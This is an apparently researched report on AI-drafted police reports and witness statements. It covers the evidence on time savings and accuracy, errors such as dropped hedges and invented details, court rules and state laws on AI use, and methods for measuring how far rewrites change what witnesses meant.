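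Short answers are a particular problem. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, raises the case of someone who says "yeah" only to show that they are listening. A model could report this as agreement, or even as a confession.

The officer's own speech also affects the draft. In the department that Adams and colleagues studied, training encouraged officers to describe their actions aloud and sum up the incident on camera, because this produced more accurate and detailed drafts. These descriptions give the model information that the audio would otherwise lack. But if the officer's summary states a witness's account more firmly than the witness did, the transcript contains both versions, and the model may use the officer's.

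The draft's structure may also affect the paraphrase. The draft typically ends with the basis for suspicion or probable cause, the legal ground for an arrest or search. A model that has to fill this section may draw those grounds from ambiguous remarks. In *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* (2025), the law professor Andrew Ferguson calls the wider concern "generative suspicion" and notes that such reports affect decisions from pretrial detention to plea bargains.

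### Effects on writing time

Axon sells Draft One mainly as a way to save time. In its product card, *Draft One*, the company promises officers "multiple hours every week". At the launch, a sergeant in Fort Collins, Colorado, said his agency was spending 82% less time writing reports. The criminologist Ian Adams considered this number flimsy because it came from officers' own estimates, according to Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?* KQED reported that reports in Fort Collins took an average of eight minutes with Draft One and 23 without. That would be a 65% reduction, which is still large, but officers may have chosen the tool for simpler incidents.

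To avoid this problem, Adams and colleagues randomly assigned 85 patrol officers in Manchester, New Hampshire, either to use Draft One (42 officers) or to write reports as usual (43). The officers wrote 755 reports during the trial, and the researchers measured the time between opening each report and submitting it.

The study found no significant difference in the time taken per report. The main analysis was less informative than planned because some reports stayed open for a very long time. It estimated a saving of 30 minutes per report, with a standard error of 40 minutes, so the true effect could have been a large saving or a large loss. A more informative analysis used the logarithm of the time, which reduces the influence of extreme values. It estimated a saving of about 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 20% faster to 20% slower. That range is consistent with a modest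 benefit but not with a saving anywhere near 82%. A comparison of 6,084 reports over a full year also found no significant effect.

The trial timed the whole report, but Draft One writes only the narrative. Officers still had to enter details of every person and piece of evidence, and many already used templates for common offences. The tool could therefore have saved time on the narrative without changing the total much. The trial also covered only one department, Manchester, and took place soon after the tool's launch.

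Police in Anchorage, Alaska, reached a similar conclusion without a randomised trial. After testing Draft One for three months, they decided in 2025 not to keep it. The deputy chief had hoped it would save significant time, but EFF reports that the time officers spent reviewing the drafts reduced the savings. The software also could not include anything an officer saw but did not mention aloud.

None of these results shows how faithful the drafts were. An officer who barely reads a draft will finish sooner than one who compares it with the recording, so a large time saving could mean that officers aren't checking the drafts carefully.

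### Studies of quality

Axon ran its own study of report quality, in which 24 experts each reviewed ten narratives without knowing which ones were written with Draft One. Two experts reviewed each narrative. According to Axon (2024), the Draft One narratives scored significantly better on terminology and coherence. Adams and colleagues note that the scores for completeness, neutrality and objectivity were similar.

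Axon attributes the higher score to more consistent use of "appropriate language and technical terms". This describes institutional register and is not evidence that a report is faithful to what the speaker meant. The English officer who wrote that a security guard had "returned" onto hospital "premises" would probably have scored well too, for similar wording.

In a later experiment by Adams and others, 92 supervisors from American police departments rated 80 reports from the Manchester trial without knowing which involved AI. Although they had spent an average of 22 years approving reports, they could not tell which reports were AI-assisted. Overall quality did not differ reliably, but the AI-assisted reports were harder to read and the supervisors rated them lower on accuracy (p = 0.038). The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) quotes Adams's estimate that this moved a typical report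 from the 50th to about the 36th percentile.

This is only moderate evidence against the tool. Just 20 of the reports used AI, and a p-value of 0.038 is not very convincing when the researchers tested several ratings. The AI-assisted reports did worse on all six ratings, but a supervisor who dislikes a report is likely to mark it down on everything, so these are not six separate findings.

The ratings also measured what Adams calls "perceived accuracy". A supervisor who reads only the report can notice a contradiction or an unlikely sequence of events, but cannot tell that a witness said "I think" on the recording if the report leaves it out.

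None of these studies compared drafts with recordings to count changes in hedges, agency or source attribution. The Australian test did compare a draft with what a witness said and found a serious reversal. But it is only one case, and journalists may have reported it because the error was striking, so it cannot show how often such errors occur.

### The frog in Heber City

Police in Heber City, Utah, began testing Draft One and a rival product, Code Four, in December 2025. During one call, a body camera picked up Disney's *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background, and the draft report described the officer turning into a frog. Sergeant Rick Keel told FOX 13 News in January 2026, "That's when we learned the importance of correcting these AI-generated reports" (quoted in SmarterArticles' *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials*, 2026). The department added more review and continued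 the trial. Keel said the tools saved him six to eight hours a week, although the draft from a staged traffic stop still needed a lot of editing, according to Particle.news' *Utah Police Press On With AI Report Trials After 'Frog' Gaffe*.

This was an error of source attribution, since dialogue from a film became part of the officer's account. It was easy to catch because even a reader who wasn't there would know that a man can't become a frog.

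SmarterArticles gives a hypothetical example of a suspect who reached "toward" his waistband in one version of a report and "into" it in another. The second version suggests that he was going for a gun and could help justify a search or a shooting. Both versions are plausible and fit the rest of the story, so an officer who remembers a hand moving near a waistband may accept either. To catch the error, the officer would need to remember the exact movement or watch the video again.

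A lost hedge is even harder for the officer to notice. The officer can try to remember the movement, but has no direct knowledge of how sure a witness was. If a witness said "I think he had a knife" and the officer left believing there was a knife, "the witness saw a knife" will look right to the officer.

As a safeguard, Axon's Draft One can insert deliberate errors that the officer has to correct, according to Adams and colleagues. This can show whether the officer read the draft, but an officer can correct obvious errors without comparing the draft with what people said. A better test would make small changes, such as removing a speaker's "I think", and count how many officers corrected them.

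### Witness statements in Hertfordshire

Hertfordshire police in England tested the Anathem Digital Assistant (ADA), which wrote in the witness's voice instead of the officer's. It transcribed video interviews with victims of domestic abuse and produced a first-person statement in two or three minutes. The officer edited the statement, and then the victim read and signed it. In *An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence to Witness Statement*, Walley and Glasspoole-Bird (2025) interviewed staff, including three officers who had used ADA, and analysed a small number of statements, all from closed cases or test transcripts rather than live prosecutions.

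English witness statements are supposed to use the witness's own words. Officers told the researchers that ADA sometimes used vocabulary the victim would not have chosen, such as "insidious", which an officer knew the victim had not said. The word also adds a judgement about the abuse, so it may change more than the tone. Early versions of ADA replaced swear words with asterisks, which could remove the wording of a threat. The name of an Indian politician, Akhilesh Yadav, appeared in a transcript for no apparent reason.

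A less obvious invention was the sentence "she is a woman of average height and brown hair". Nobody in the interview had described the woman, according to *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (Calder, Oswald and colleagues, 2026). Such descriptions are ordinary in witness statements, and a witness who knew the woman might well sign this one if it were true. But a defence lawyer could then question the witness about a description she never gave.

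ADA also had trouble structuring accounts. It included people who had nothing to do with the offence, such as a victim's new partner, and grouped similar incidents, which made the timeline jump around. Officers often had to put events back in order. In domestic abuse cases, the order can show whether a threat came before or after an assault.

The tool also changed some interviews. One officer rearranged the questions to match the sections of the statement. Because ADA worked only from sound, officers had to bring up visible injuries aloud. One described pointing out a victim's bruise, asking how it happened and then adding, "Is that from the offender?" If the victim just says yes to the last question and the statement reads "I have a bruise from when he hit me", a reader will not know that the officer noticed the bruise and suggested the cause.

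Several officers, however, said that they listened better when they did not have to type. One who normally took three or four pages of notes needed less than one. An officer with dyslexia found it much easier to build rapport and thought their statements had improved. These advantages matter because a distracted interviewer may miss a hedge or fail to ask what the victim meant. Another officer preferred to write during the interview because writing revealed gaps while the witness was still there to fill them.

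Walley and Glasspoole-Bird studied the project between December 2024 and March 2025, when it was paused and a second version was ready for trials. They concluded that the first version had not yet proved the concept and that experienced officers wrote better statements. Adams cites their evaluation as showing an increase of 18.5 minutes per incident, but Walley and Glasspoole-Bird warn that there were too few ADA incidents to draw firm conclusions about time.

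### Other British uses

Calder and colleagues list 15 police tasks that language models could do in England and Wales within five years, and 17 risks. Besides transcribing and translating interviews, a model could suggest questions, turn a transcript into a chronological witness statement, list legal points missing from a statement, and find passages in different statements that support each other. It could also write the case summary that prosecutors use to decide on a charge. Some forces are already testing such tools. The list identifies possible problems from published research and legal reasoning, but doesn't measure how often they occur.

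One risk arises when several officers attend the same incident. Their statements are often similar already, and a language model could make them almost identical, which would let a defence lawyer suggest collusion. A Swedish court inferred collusion between two sisters because both compared a bruise to a coin. Conversely, if one tool gives several statements the same wording and another searches them for corroboration, the second may mistake the shared wording for independent agreement.

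The instructions given to the model also affect how faithful the paraphrase is, and an officer may not want a faithful one. *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal* (Dolan and Hill, 2026) describes an officer who gave Microsoft Copilot the transcript of a victim's interview and asked for "the most impactful victim personal statement possible", saying that the goal was the highest sentence. A victim personal statement tells the court how a crime has affected someone. Copilot's statement drew on the interview, but the officer had in effect asked it to make the harm sound as bad as possible, whatever the victim had meant to convey.

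Police.AI, the new national centre for AI in policing, paused some forces' use of AI to prepare court statements because it wanted proper assessments and safeguards first, according to VinciWorks, a training company. VinciWorks reports that an official named Murray said such technology should be reliable "beyond reasonable doubt". To show that a tool met this standard, a force would first have to measure the tool's errors.

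Opinion on these uses is divided. In *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation*, Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues (2026) brought together 30 police officers, community representatives and academics. Five groups rated the use of AI to transcribe or translate calls, statements and interviews. One considered it low risk, three medium risk and one unacceptable. A rape victim who spoke to the press about Hertfordshire's tool was more direct, asking, "How could you trust it was taking down what has been said?" (DESIblitz quotes her.)

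### Can officers catch the errors?

Axon and the police forces that use Draft One rely on officers to review the drafts. The Boulder police spokesperson told Westword that every report is "100 percent the responsibility of each officer who authors it". In nearby Aurora, officers typically copy the draft into a Word document and correct it before transferring it to the records system. Officers in Hertfordshire thought a final statement should never misrepresent the witness, because both the officer and the witness read it.

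Supporters can also fairly point out that police reports were never very faithful. Officers have long reused standard phrases, and many reports of the same kind of case sound alike, as a review in Jotwell observes. The English officers who left out and added details in witness statements did so without any software. Draft One at least starts from a recording that a lawyer may later be able to check, while most English witness interviews leave no recording.

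The ACLU (2024) doubts that officers will review drafts as carefully as this defence requires. It also argues that reading a draft first can contaminate the officer's memory, which the report is supposed to record. This objection would apply even to a very accurate tool. If the draft states that a man reached into his waistband, the officer may later remember it that way and sincerely testify to it. The draft can also act as an anchor, leading officers to correct it too little. An officer who would have written "he seemed nervous" might leave "he was visibly agitated" because it seems close enough.

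No trial of Draft One has tested either effect. The experiments on altered statements suggest that officers would miss some errors, since people overlooked changes even in accounts they had written themselves. Supervisors in the Manchester study were strict, approving only about 22% of reports at the first attempt. But they approved AI-assisted reports as often as the others, even though they rated the AI-assisted ones less complete and less accurate.

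Some prosecutors share these concerns. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, told police not to use AI for reports. They wrote that they did not fear new technology but had "legitimate concerns about some of the products on the market now", according to Rude Vulture's *Police increasingly using Generative AI to Write Police Reports Despite Great Dangers*. In Michigan, where a small but growing number of departments use such tools, the Wayne County prosecutor has urged caution, as Jones (2026) reports in *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports*. Prosecutors have reason to worry, because a case can collapse if an officer cannot defend the report.

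AI drafting can make it harder for the defence to cross-examine an officer. A lawyer can ask why the report uses "into" rather than "toward", but the officer may not know whether the word came from memory or from the software. Draft One does not keep its first draft, so the lawyer may have nothing to compare with the final report. Calder and colleagues expect defence barristers to use errors in a witness's statement against the witness, even if the model caused them.

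An officer could protect their own memory by writing or dictating a short account before opening the AI draft. Someone also has to check the draft against the recording to protect what other people said, at least where it reports a witness's or suspect's words. Fortune (2024) describes an Oklahoma City sergeant whose camera recorded nearly an hour of a search with a police dog. He would normally have spent 30 to 45 minutes writing the report, so checking an AI draft against the whole recording would have taken longer than writing the report himself.

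## Court rules and laws on AI in statements and reports

An officer who checks every draft against the recording loses much of the time the software saved, so how carefully people check may depend on what the law requires. Courts in England and Australia have rules or proposals on the wording of witness statements, and Utah and California have laws on police reports written with AI. Some of these forbid AI-generated wording, some require people to disclose it, and some make lawyers or police keep the material needed to check it.

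Suppose a witness says "I think he pushed him", and a language model writes "he pushed him". The rules differ in whether they prohibit this change and whether they make it possible to discover.

| Rule | Applies to | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Practice Direction 57AC | Trial witness statements in the Business and Property Courts of England and Wales | In force for statements signed since 6 April 2021 |
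| Civil Justice Council's declaration | Witnesses of fact in civil cases in England and Wales | Recommended in October 2026, and needs a new practice direction |
| Practice note SC Gen 23 | Evidence in the Supreme Court of New South Wales | In force since 3 February 2025 |
| SB 180 | Police reports in Utah | In force since May 2025 |
| SB 524 | Police reports in California | In force since 1 January 2026 |

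### The witness's own words

Civil courts in England and Wales require a trial witness statement to be in the witness's own words "if practicable". The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Practice Direction 57AC (Witness Evidence at Trial)* (2022) sets stricter rules for the Business and Property Courts, which hear commercial disputes. The witness must sign a confirmation that the statement gives only their own knowledge and recollection, "in my own words", and that nobody encouraged them to include anything else. Their lawyer must certify that the witness has had the rules explained and that the statement appears to comply.

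The direction does not mention AI. But the Civil Justice Council's *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026) reports that the White Book, the standard commentary on English civil procedure, interprets the own-words rules as excluding most use of generative AI in drafting.

On important disputed facts, the statement should also say how well the witness recalls them. None of the other rules deals so directly with certainty. If the push is in dispute, "he pushed him" alone does not comply with the direction, even if it is true. However, a witness who says "I think" may have a clear memory. They may remember well that a van blocked the view, and have inferred the push from the way the man fell. "I recall this well" would then be accurate but would leave out their doubt about the push.

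Under the direction, lawyers interviewing a witness should also avoid leading questions on important contested matters, record the interview as fully and accurately as possible, and keep the record. If they draft the statement, they should not go beyond that record. If something is missing, they should ask the witness an open question instead of proposing wording to approve. A lawyer following these rules could not have suggested the word "threatening" to Rock's security guard.

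A statement that reads "He pushed him" goes beyond a note that reads "I think he pushed him", so it breaches the direction whether a lawyer or a model removed the hedge. The other side may never find out, though. The direction accepts a written note in place of a recording, so the lawyer can leave out "I think" while taking the note. It also preserves legal privilege, so the other side usually cannot see the note.

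A court that finds a breach can strike out the statement, order a new draft, impose costs or have the witness give evidence orally. Oral evidence seems the best remedy when a statement leaves out a witness's hedge, because the judge can hear how sure the witness is.

### The ban in New South Wales

The Supreme Court of New South Wales' *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (Gen AI)* (2025), known as SC Gen 23, forbids using generative AI to produce the content of witness statements or affidavits (sworn written statements). It also forbids using generative AI for "altering, embellishing, strengthening or diluting or otherwise rephrasing" a witness's evidence. Removing "I think" strengthens the evidence, so the note prohibits the change in the example. Each statement must also disclose that generative AI did not generate its content. The court can allow AI for an exhibit in exceptional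 cases, but the note makes no such exception for the statement itself.

New South Wales' civil procedure rules now include a rule on generative AI in affidavits, 35.3B, according to the legal publisher By Lawyers. The Local Court of New South Wales' *Practice Note* applies the Supreme Court's note on generative AI, SC Gen 23, to all proceedings in that lower court from 12 January 2026. SC Gen 23 may still change, since Chief Justice Bell's (2025) *Statement regarding use of Gen AI* invited lawyers to comment on it by 18 December 2025.

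SC Gen 23 exempts software that only corrects spelling or grammar, transcribes or translates, provided it does not generate substantive content. It also lets lawyers use AI to summarise transcripts and for work that is "merely preparatory" to drafting. Software can remove a hedge during any of these tasks, as when GPT-5 mini removed "I believe" while correcting a student's grammar. A tool that removes a hedge has gone beyond the exemption, but its user may not notice.

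Summaries are a harder case. A solicitor might ask a model to summarise an interview, read "he pushed him" in the summary, then type the statement by hand. The solicitor could argue that the model did only preparatory work, even though it strengthened the evidence as much as if it had written the statement. The witness would probably sign the disclosure in good faith.

The note would not help anyone discover this, because it does not require lawyers to keep interview notes or the software's output. An expert witness who gets permission to use AI, however, must normally keep a record of how they used it, including any prompts, and attach it to the report. The court presumably did not require such records for ordinary witnesses because it had banned the use altogether, but a ban is hard to enforce without them.

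### The proposed English declaration

In a February 2026 consultation, the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil justice in England and Wales, first proposed a rule close to the Australian one. It suggested that the lawyer responsible for a trial statement should declare that AI had not generated its content, including by "strengthening, diluting or rephrasing" the evidence. The declaration would not cover transcription and other administrative uses.

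Responses were divided. In June the Council reported concerns that AI could reshape or embellish evidence in ways that "may not be immediately apparent", according to Legal Futures' *Civil and criminal courts put focus on witnesses’ use of AI* (2026). Its working group also observed that many of these concerns were not new, and that existing safeguards such as cross-examination might be enough. The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers opposed the declaration, warning of lost efficiency and "satellite litigation" (side disputes about the declaration itself), according to Legal Futures' *Declarations on AI in witness statements “would reduce efficiency”*.

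The final report, published in October, changed both the wording of the declaration and who makes it. A witness of fact would now declare that no AI tool had "generated or influenced" the substantive content of the statement. The working group stressed that it was concerned with "the result of such use", not with the tool, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts “should have to declare AI use”* (2026). The declaration would therefore not bar any particular software, as Carolino (2026) points out in *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings*. In the report, the working group makes 15 recommendations and asks the committee that writes the civil procedure rules for a new practice direction, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*.

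The February wording plainly covered the loss of "I think". The October wording probably does too, since whether a witness saw a push or only believes there was one is a matter of substance. Judging AI use by its effect on the statement is sensible, because people can still use a spelling checker as long as it doesn't change the claim. But the word "influenced" is vague, and lawyers worry that it could cover even routine preparation and research, according to Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements*.

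A witness who makes the declaration in place of the lawyer may not know what software the solicitor used on the interview notes, and may not notice a missing hedge. The declaration may deter people from asking a chatbot to write their evidence, but it is unlikely to reveal small, unintended changes.

The Council's interim report warned that statements prepared with AI could mislead unless lawyers had to keep records, notes or audio of the interview. Practice Direction 57AC already directs lawyers to keep a record, but only in the Business and Property Courts.

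### English criminal cases

Neither the practice direction nor the Council's proposal applies to criminal cases, where police write most of the statements discussed earlier. The Court of Appeal has instead dealt with AI case by case. In *R v Gibson* (September 2026), an officer had asked Copilot to make the victim personal statement as "impactful" as possible. The court called this "deplorable" and said that no officer should ever prepare a witness statement "in this way". But it found that the statement had not increased the sentence, because the sentencing judge had recognised the rhetoric and relied only on facts that the victim had given in the interview.

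It is unclear which uses of AI the phrase "in this way" covers. Dolan and Hill think the court objected to the corruption of the evidence, not to AI as such. If an officer asked Copilot for a neutral statement and received "he pushed him", that would be quite different from what the officer in *Gibson* did, and the ruling does not clearly forbid it.

Another appeal in 2026 shows why it helps to preserve AI material. The main witness in a rape trial had used AI to prepare for cross-examination, and the notes were still on the witness's phone. The trial judge stopped the case because he or she considered this coaching. The Court of Appeal reversed the decision, partly because the jury could see exactly what the AI had suggested. The witness had also given their main account in a recorded interview long before using AI, so the jury could compare the later answers with it. The judges discouraged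 all witnesses from preparing with AI, and suggested that police chiefs, prosecutors and the criminal rule committee consider how to regulate it.

### Police reports in Utah and California

Utah and California both passed laws on AI-written police reports in 2025. Both laws require police departments to have a policy, but California's requires much more.

| Requirement | Utah, SB 180 | California, SB 524 |
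|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The report says that it contains AI-generated content | The report says that AI wrote all or part of it, and names each program used |
| Certification | The author certifies that they have read it and checked its accuracy | The officer signs to verify that they have reviewed it and that the facts are true and correct |
| First draft | No duty to keep it | The department keeps it for as long as the final report |
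| Audit trail | None | It identifies who used the AI and any video or audio used, and the department keeps it for as long as the report |

In both states, a report could contain "he pushed him" and still meet every disclosure and certification requirement. A defence lawyer can learn from the disclosure that software wrote some of the text, but not which sentences. If most reports in a department carry the same notice, readers may also start to ignore it.

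The certification is a poor check for this kind of error, because an officer who believes that the man pushed the victim can honestly sign that the facts are true even though the witness's doubt is missing. The English confirmation is better in this respect because it covers whether the words and the recollection are the witness's own.

California's requirement to keep the first draft would help reveal some changes. If the software wrote "the witness thought he pushed him" and the officer shortened it to "he pushed him", comparing the two versions would show who removed the doubt. In the example, however, the model removed "I think" before producing the first draft, so the comparison would show that the officer hadn't made the change but not that the witness's meaning had been changed.

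Only the recording could show that. The audit trail is therefore the more useful safeguard, since it tells a lawyer which footage to ask for. The trail must identify the footage, but that does not preserve it, and a department may delete video sooner than it deletes reports. Even so, California's law comes closest to letting an outsider trace a sentence in the report back to what the witness said. Axon's Draft One did not originally keep its first drafts, so California departments that use it need a way to save them.

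Under SB 524, an AI draft also does not count as the officer's statement. This is fair to an officer who corrected the draft, but it may make it harder for a lawyer to present an earlier version as something the officer said.

### The objection that people already reword statements

Lawyers and police officers changed people's words long before language models existed. In 2019 a working group of English judges and lawyers found that commercial witness statements usually resulted from "the polishing of numerous drafts" and ended up "far from the witness's own words", according to TLT's *The future of witness statements in the Business and Property Courts*. Practice Direction 57AC was the response. Dolan and Hill add that no rule requires witnesses to write their own statements, and that police officers and lawyers may properly draft them. A critic could reasonably ask why SC Gen 23 forbids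 using a model to rephrase a sentence but does not address rephrasing by a solicitor.

The objection is right that a judge who reads "he pushed him" is equally misled whether a person or an AI dropped the hedge. This is a good argument for rules that apply to every drafter, as Practice Direction 57AC does. The Civil Justice Council accepted the parallel between AI and lawyers when it considered a lawyer who uses AI to find a better way of putting what the witness said. It noted that lawyers might make such improvements themselves, but that doing so appears to go beyond what the direction permits.

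The poor record of human drafting, including the 15 police statements that Milne and colleagues compared with recordings, is a weaker argument for leaving AI unregulated than for keeping better evidence of what people said. Software makes that evidence easier to keep, because a program can save the transcript, the instructions and every draft, whereas an officer who rewords an answer in their head leaves no record of the change.

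### People who struggle to write

A ban is hardest on people who have no lawyer. SC Gen 23 applies to them too, so someone with dyslexia or little schooling cannot ask a chatbot to put a muddled account in order. They can still dictate the account, because the note exempts transcription, and use software to correct the spelling. These help, but they do not fix an account that is told out of order and leaves out what matters.

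Other courts and advisers have put more weight on access to justice. The Lawyer Mag's *Victoria Supreme Court issues practice note and judicial guidelines on AI use* reports that the Supreme Court of Victoria allows AI tools under a practice note that acknowledges they may improve access to justice. The Civil Justice Council thought it undesirable to discourage people without lawyers from using AI. It left them out of its main proposals and, in its final report, called for urgent work on guidance for them.

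The Council's consultation also suggested letting parties use publicly available machine translation for a statement in a foreign language if they name the tool, because the other side would have the original and could check the translation. Courts could treat rewriting the same way. A person who struggles to write could use a model to organise their account if they also filed their own version, however rough. The judge would then have a readable statement, and anyone who doubted the line "he pushed him" could check the original and see that the person had written "I think he pushed him".

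## How changes of meaning can be measured

A judge can check a single disputed line by comparing the original account with the rewritten one, but a police force choosing a rewriting tool needs to know how often the tool changes the meaning of such lines, and in which direction. Milne and colleagues answered a similar question about human officers by comparing 15 recorded interviews with the signed statements. A similar comparison could test a language model, but it should count lost hedges, changes in who did what, and missing sources separately.

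### The test

1. Two people transcribe the recording separately, then settle their differences by listening again. They do this before seeing the rewrite, because a suggested wording can change what people hear. They mark unclear words instead of guessing.
2. Coders split the transcript and the rewrite into single claims and match each claim with its counterpart. If the speaker only said "yes", the claim includes what the question asked.
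3. They code each pair for certainty, agency and source attribution. A spoken claim without a counterpart is an omission, and a written claim without one is an addition.
4. They count each direction separately, such as accidents that became deliberate acts and deliberate acts that became accidents.
5. Human transcribers and officers write their own versions from the same material. The coders treat these the same way, without knowing who or what wrote them.

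Splitting an account into claims takes judgement. In "I think he pushed him and he fell", coders have to decide whether "I think" applies to the fall as well as the push. Software can match the claims, but a bad match can show a change that isn't there or hide an omission. Belem and colleagues used a language model to match claims when they tested whole documents. On 160 medical examples in which they had deliberately raised, lowered or kept the certainty, the model's results generally went in the right direction, but no independent raters checked the matches.

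Coders should also note whether the speaker hedged the claims that the rewrite omits. If a rewrite leaves out every hedged claim, coders who compare only the claims found in both versions will find no lost hedges, even though the speaker now seems surer. Paige, Soubki and colleagues (2024), in *Training LLMs to Recognize Hedges in Spontaneous Narratives*, cite an experiment in which people retelling a story were also less likely to pass on hedged details, even though they remembered them better.

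AI drafts should be compared with statements written by officers, because a tool that loses a fifth of all hedges might still do better than an officer. Officers normally write while interviewing, so working from a recording would be easier than their usual job. A fair test should therefore include statements they wrote during the interview. It should also score the AI draft before and after an officer edits it, since the edited version goes into the file.

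Even a large test can miss a rare error. If coders find no serious change in n independent claims, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n with 95% confidence, or about 1% for 300 claims. Claims from one interview are not independent, so the real uncertainty is larger.

This test is hard to run because real interviews are confidential. A police force could run it on closed cases, using its own computers, and publish only the coding rules and the counts, but outsiders could not check the coding unless the force gave an auditor access. Researchers can share mock interviews more freely, but a mock witness has nothing at stake and may hedge differently from a real one.

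### Ten claims from one interview

Suppose a man fell at a bus stop and hurt his head. The police suspect that a man in a red coat pushed him, but the suspect says he slipped. This invented table pairs a witness's words with the statement a model wrote.

| | Spoken | Written | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "I got there about ten at night." | "I arrived at about 10pm." | None |
| 2 | "Two men were arguing." | "Two males were arguing." | None |
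| 3 | "One had a red coat on." | "I believe one wore a red coat." | Added hedge |
| 4 | Asked "Was the one in red drunk?": "Yeah, probably." | "The one in red was probably drunk." | Lost attribution |
| 5 | "The other one's bag fell." | "The other one dropped his bag." | Changed agency |
| 6 | "I think the one in red pushed him." | "The one in red pushed him." | Lost hedge |
| 7 | "He fell against the shelter." | "He fell against the bus shelter." | None |
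| 8 | "A woman told me he hit his head." | "He hit his head." | Lost attribution |
| 9 | "I rang for an ambulance." | "I called an ambulance." | None |
| 10 | "It came in maybe ten minutes." | "It arrived in ten minutes." | Lost hedge |

Omitting "a woman told me" also makes the head injury sound more certain, but the omission counts here only as lost attribution so that it isn't counted twice.

Each rate should use only the claims in which that change was possible, because an account without hedges can't lose any.

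| Measure | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Lost hedges | 2 of 4 claims with a spoken hedge | 50% |
| Added hedges | 1 of 6 claims without one | 17% |
| Changed agency | 1 of 8 claims about an action or event | 12.5% |
| Lost attribution | 2 of 2 claims that came from a question or another person | 100% |

With numbers this small, the counts are more informative than the percentages.

Averaging makes the paraphrase of the statement look more faithful. The coders made 30 decisions, three for each of the ten claims, and found six changes, so a developer could report that the model preserved 80% of the features. If a lost hedge counts as +1 and an added hedge as −1, the two lost hedges and one added hedge partly cancel, and the average change in certainty is only (2 − 1)/10 = 0.1.

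Suppose another model writes the same statement, except that it keeps "I think" before the push and drops "about" from the time of arrival. It also loses two of the four hedges, so every rate and both averages stay the same. But dropping "about" probably doesn't matter, whereas dropping "I think" makes the witness sound sure of what the suspect denies.

### Weighting by legal consequence

One remedy is to give each claim a weight w according to how much it could affect the case. If d is 1 for a changed claim and 0 for an unchanged one, then:

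Weighted change rate = Σ(w × d) / Σw

Suppose the push has a weight of 10. The drunkenness, the fall and the head injury have a weight of 3 each, and the other six claims have a weight of 1 each, for a total of 25. The changed claims in the original rewrite add up to 19, or 76%. In the version that keeps "I think" before the push, they add up to 10, or 40%. Without weights, both versions change six of the ten claims.

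The weights can be criticised as arbitrary. With a weight of 5 for the push, the two rates would be 70% and 50%, a much smaller gap. Which claim matters most can also change as the case develops. If the suspect says he was never at the bus stop, the red coat becomes crucial, and "I believe" weakens the evidence that he was there. Prosecution and defence lawyers might disagree about the weights, and a developer who chose them after seeing the results could make almost any tool look good.

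Lawyers from both sides should set the weight of each claim from the recording, before anyone sees the rewrite. The test should also list every change to a heavily weighted claim, whatever the average score. People would then use the weights mainly to decide what to check first, and the exact values would matter less.

Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025) offer a possible starting point in *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*. They had language models summarise 200 Swiss court decisions from the viewpoint of a judge, a prosecutor or another lawyer. A separate model extracted the facts from each decision, labelled them as favourable, unfavourable or neutral to one party, and checked which ones each summary included. Bias was measured as the share of favourable facts included minus the share of unfavourable facts included. The summaries tended to favour the assigned role, even when the models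 were told to be balanced.

The same method could show whether a police summary leaves out facts that help the suspect. But it checks only whether a fact is present, so "the one in red pushed him" would probably count as a match for the hedged version. It also relies on written judgments, in which a court has already decided which facts matter.

### Scores that miss a changed claim

ROUGE, a common score for summaries, counts the words that two texts share. Its simplest version combines the share of the rewrite's words that occur in the source (precision, P) with the share of the source's words that occur in the rewrite (recall, R):

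F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1, a word-overlap score, can rate a paraphrase that drops a speaker's hedge above one that keeps it. If the source is "I think he pushed him", the paraphrase "I believe he shoved him" shares three of its five words with the source. Its precision (the share of its words found in the source) and recall (the share of the source's words found in it) are both 0.6, and so is F1, their harmonic mean. "He pushed him" loses the hedge but has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.6, which gives an F1 of 0.75.

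Embedding similarity allows for synonyms but is not very sensitive to certainty. When Belem and colleagues had models edit scientific findings to raise or lower their certainty, the median similarity between the original and edited sentences was close to 1.

Entailment tests look more suitable, because they check whether a source supports each sentence of a rewrite. *Faithful by Design* (2026) applied one to 1,800 clinical trial summaries written by language models. A small program estimated the probability that the trial record supported each sentence, and the faithfulness score was the share of sentences with a probability above 0.5.

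A statement can pass such a test in several ways:

- It leaves out a claim. The program checks only the sentences that are there.
- It adds a hedge. If he pushed him, then it is also true that he may have pushed him.
- It removes an agent. "I dropped it" supports "it fell".
- It hides a question. If the witness agreed that the man was drunk, the transcript supports "he was drunk", whoever raised the subject.

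A strict test should reject a paraphrase that drops "I think", since believing that someone pushed a man does not establish that he did. But many readers would infer a push from "I think he pushed him", so the program might put the probability that the paraphrase follows from the original above 0.5 and accept it. Even if the program rejects that sentence, a 20-sentence statement with no other rejections would still score 95%. Running the test in both directions would catch many added hedges and omissions, but not the missing question.

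These changes are hard to measure partly because they are ordinary kinds of paraphrase. The categories of paraphrase in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) include changes of modal verb ("may", "must"), switches such as from active to passive voice, and switches between direct and indirect speech. Many of these changes are harmless, but a program that has learned to accept them as paraphrases could also approve the few that alter what the speaker meant.

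### Tools for certainty, agency and source

| Feature | Tool | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | List of hedging words | Ignores context and tone of voice |
| Certainty | Trained classifier | Works best on text like its training examples |
| Certainty | LLM judge | Can report changes that aren't there, and may favour confident wording |
| Agency | Semantic-role labelling | Identifies who acted, but not whether they meant to |
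| Agency | Transitivity coding | Takes time and judgement |
| Source | Annotation of sources and beliefs | Does not show whether a question supplied the wording |

A word list is easy to use and check, but the same words can express doubt in one sentence and not in another. Paige and colleagues point out that "I think" may not be a hedge when it answers "So what do *you* think?" Stress also matters, since "*I* think he'll win!" sounds confident and "I *think* he'll win?" does not. *Investigating Subjective Factors of Argument Strength* (2025) added simple grammar rules to its word list to exclude some false matches in written arguments, but such rules can't recover the stress in a recording.

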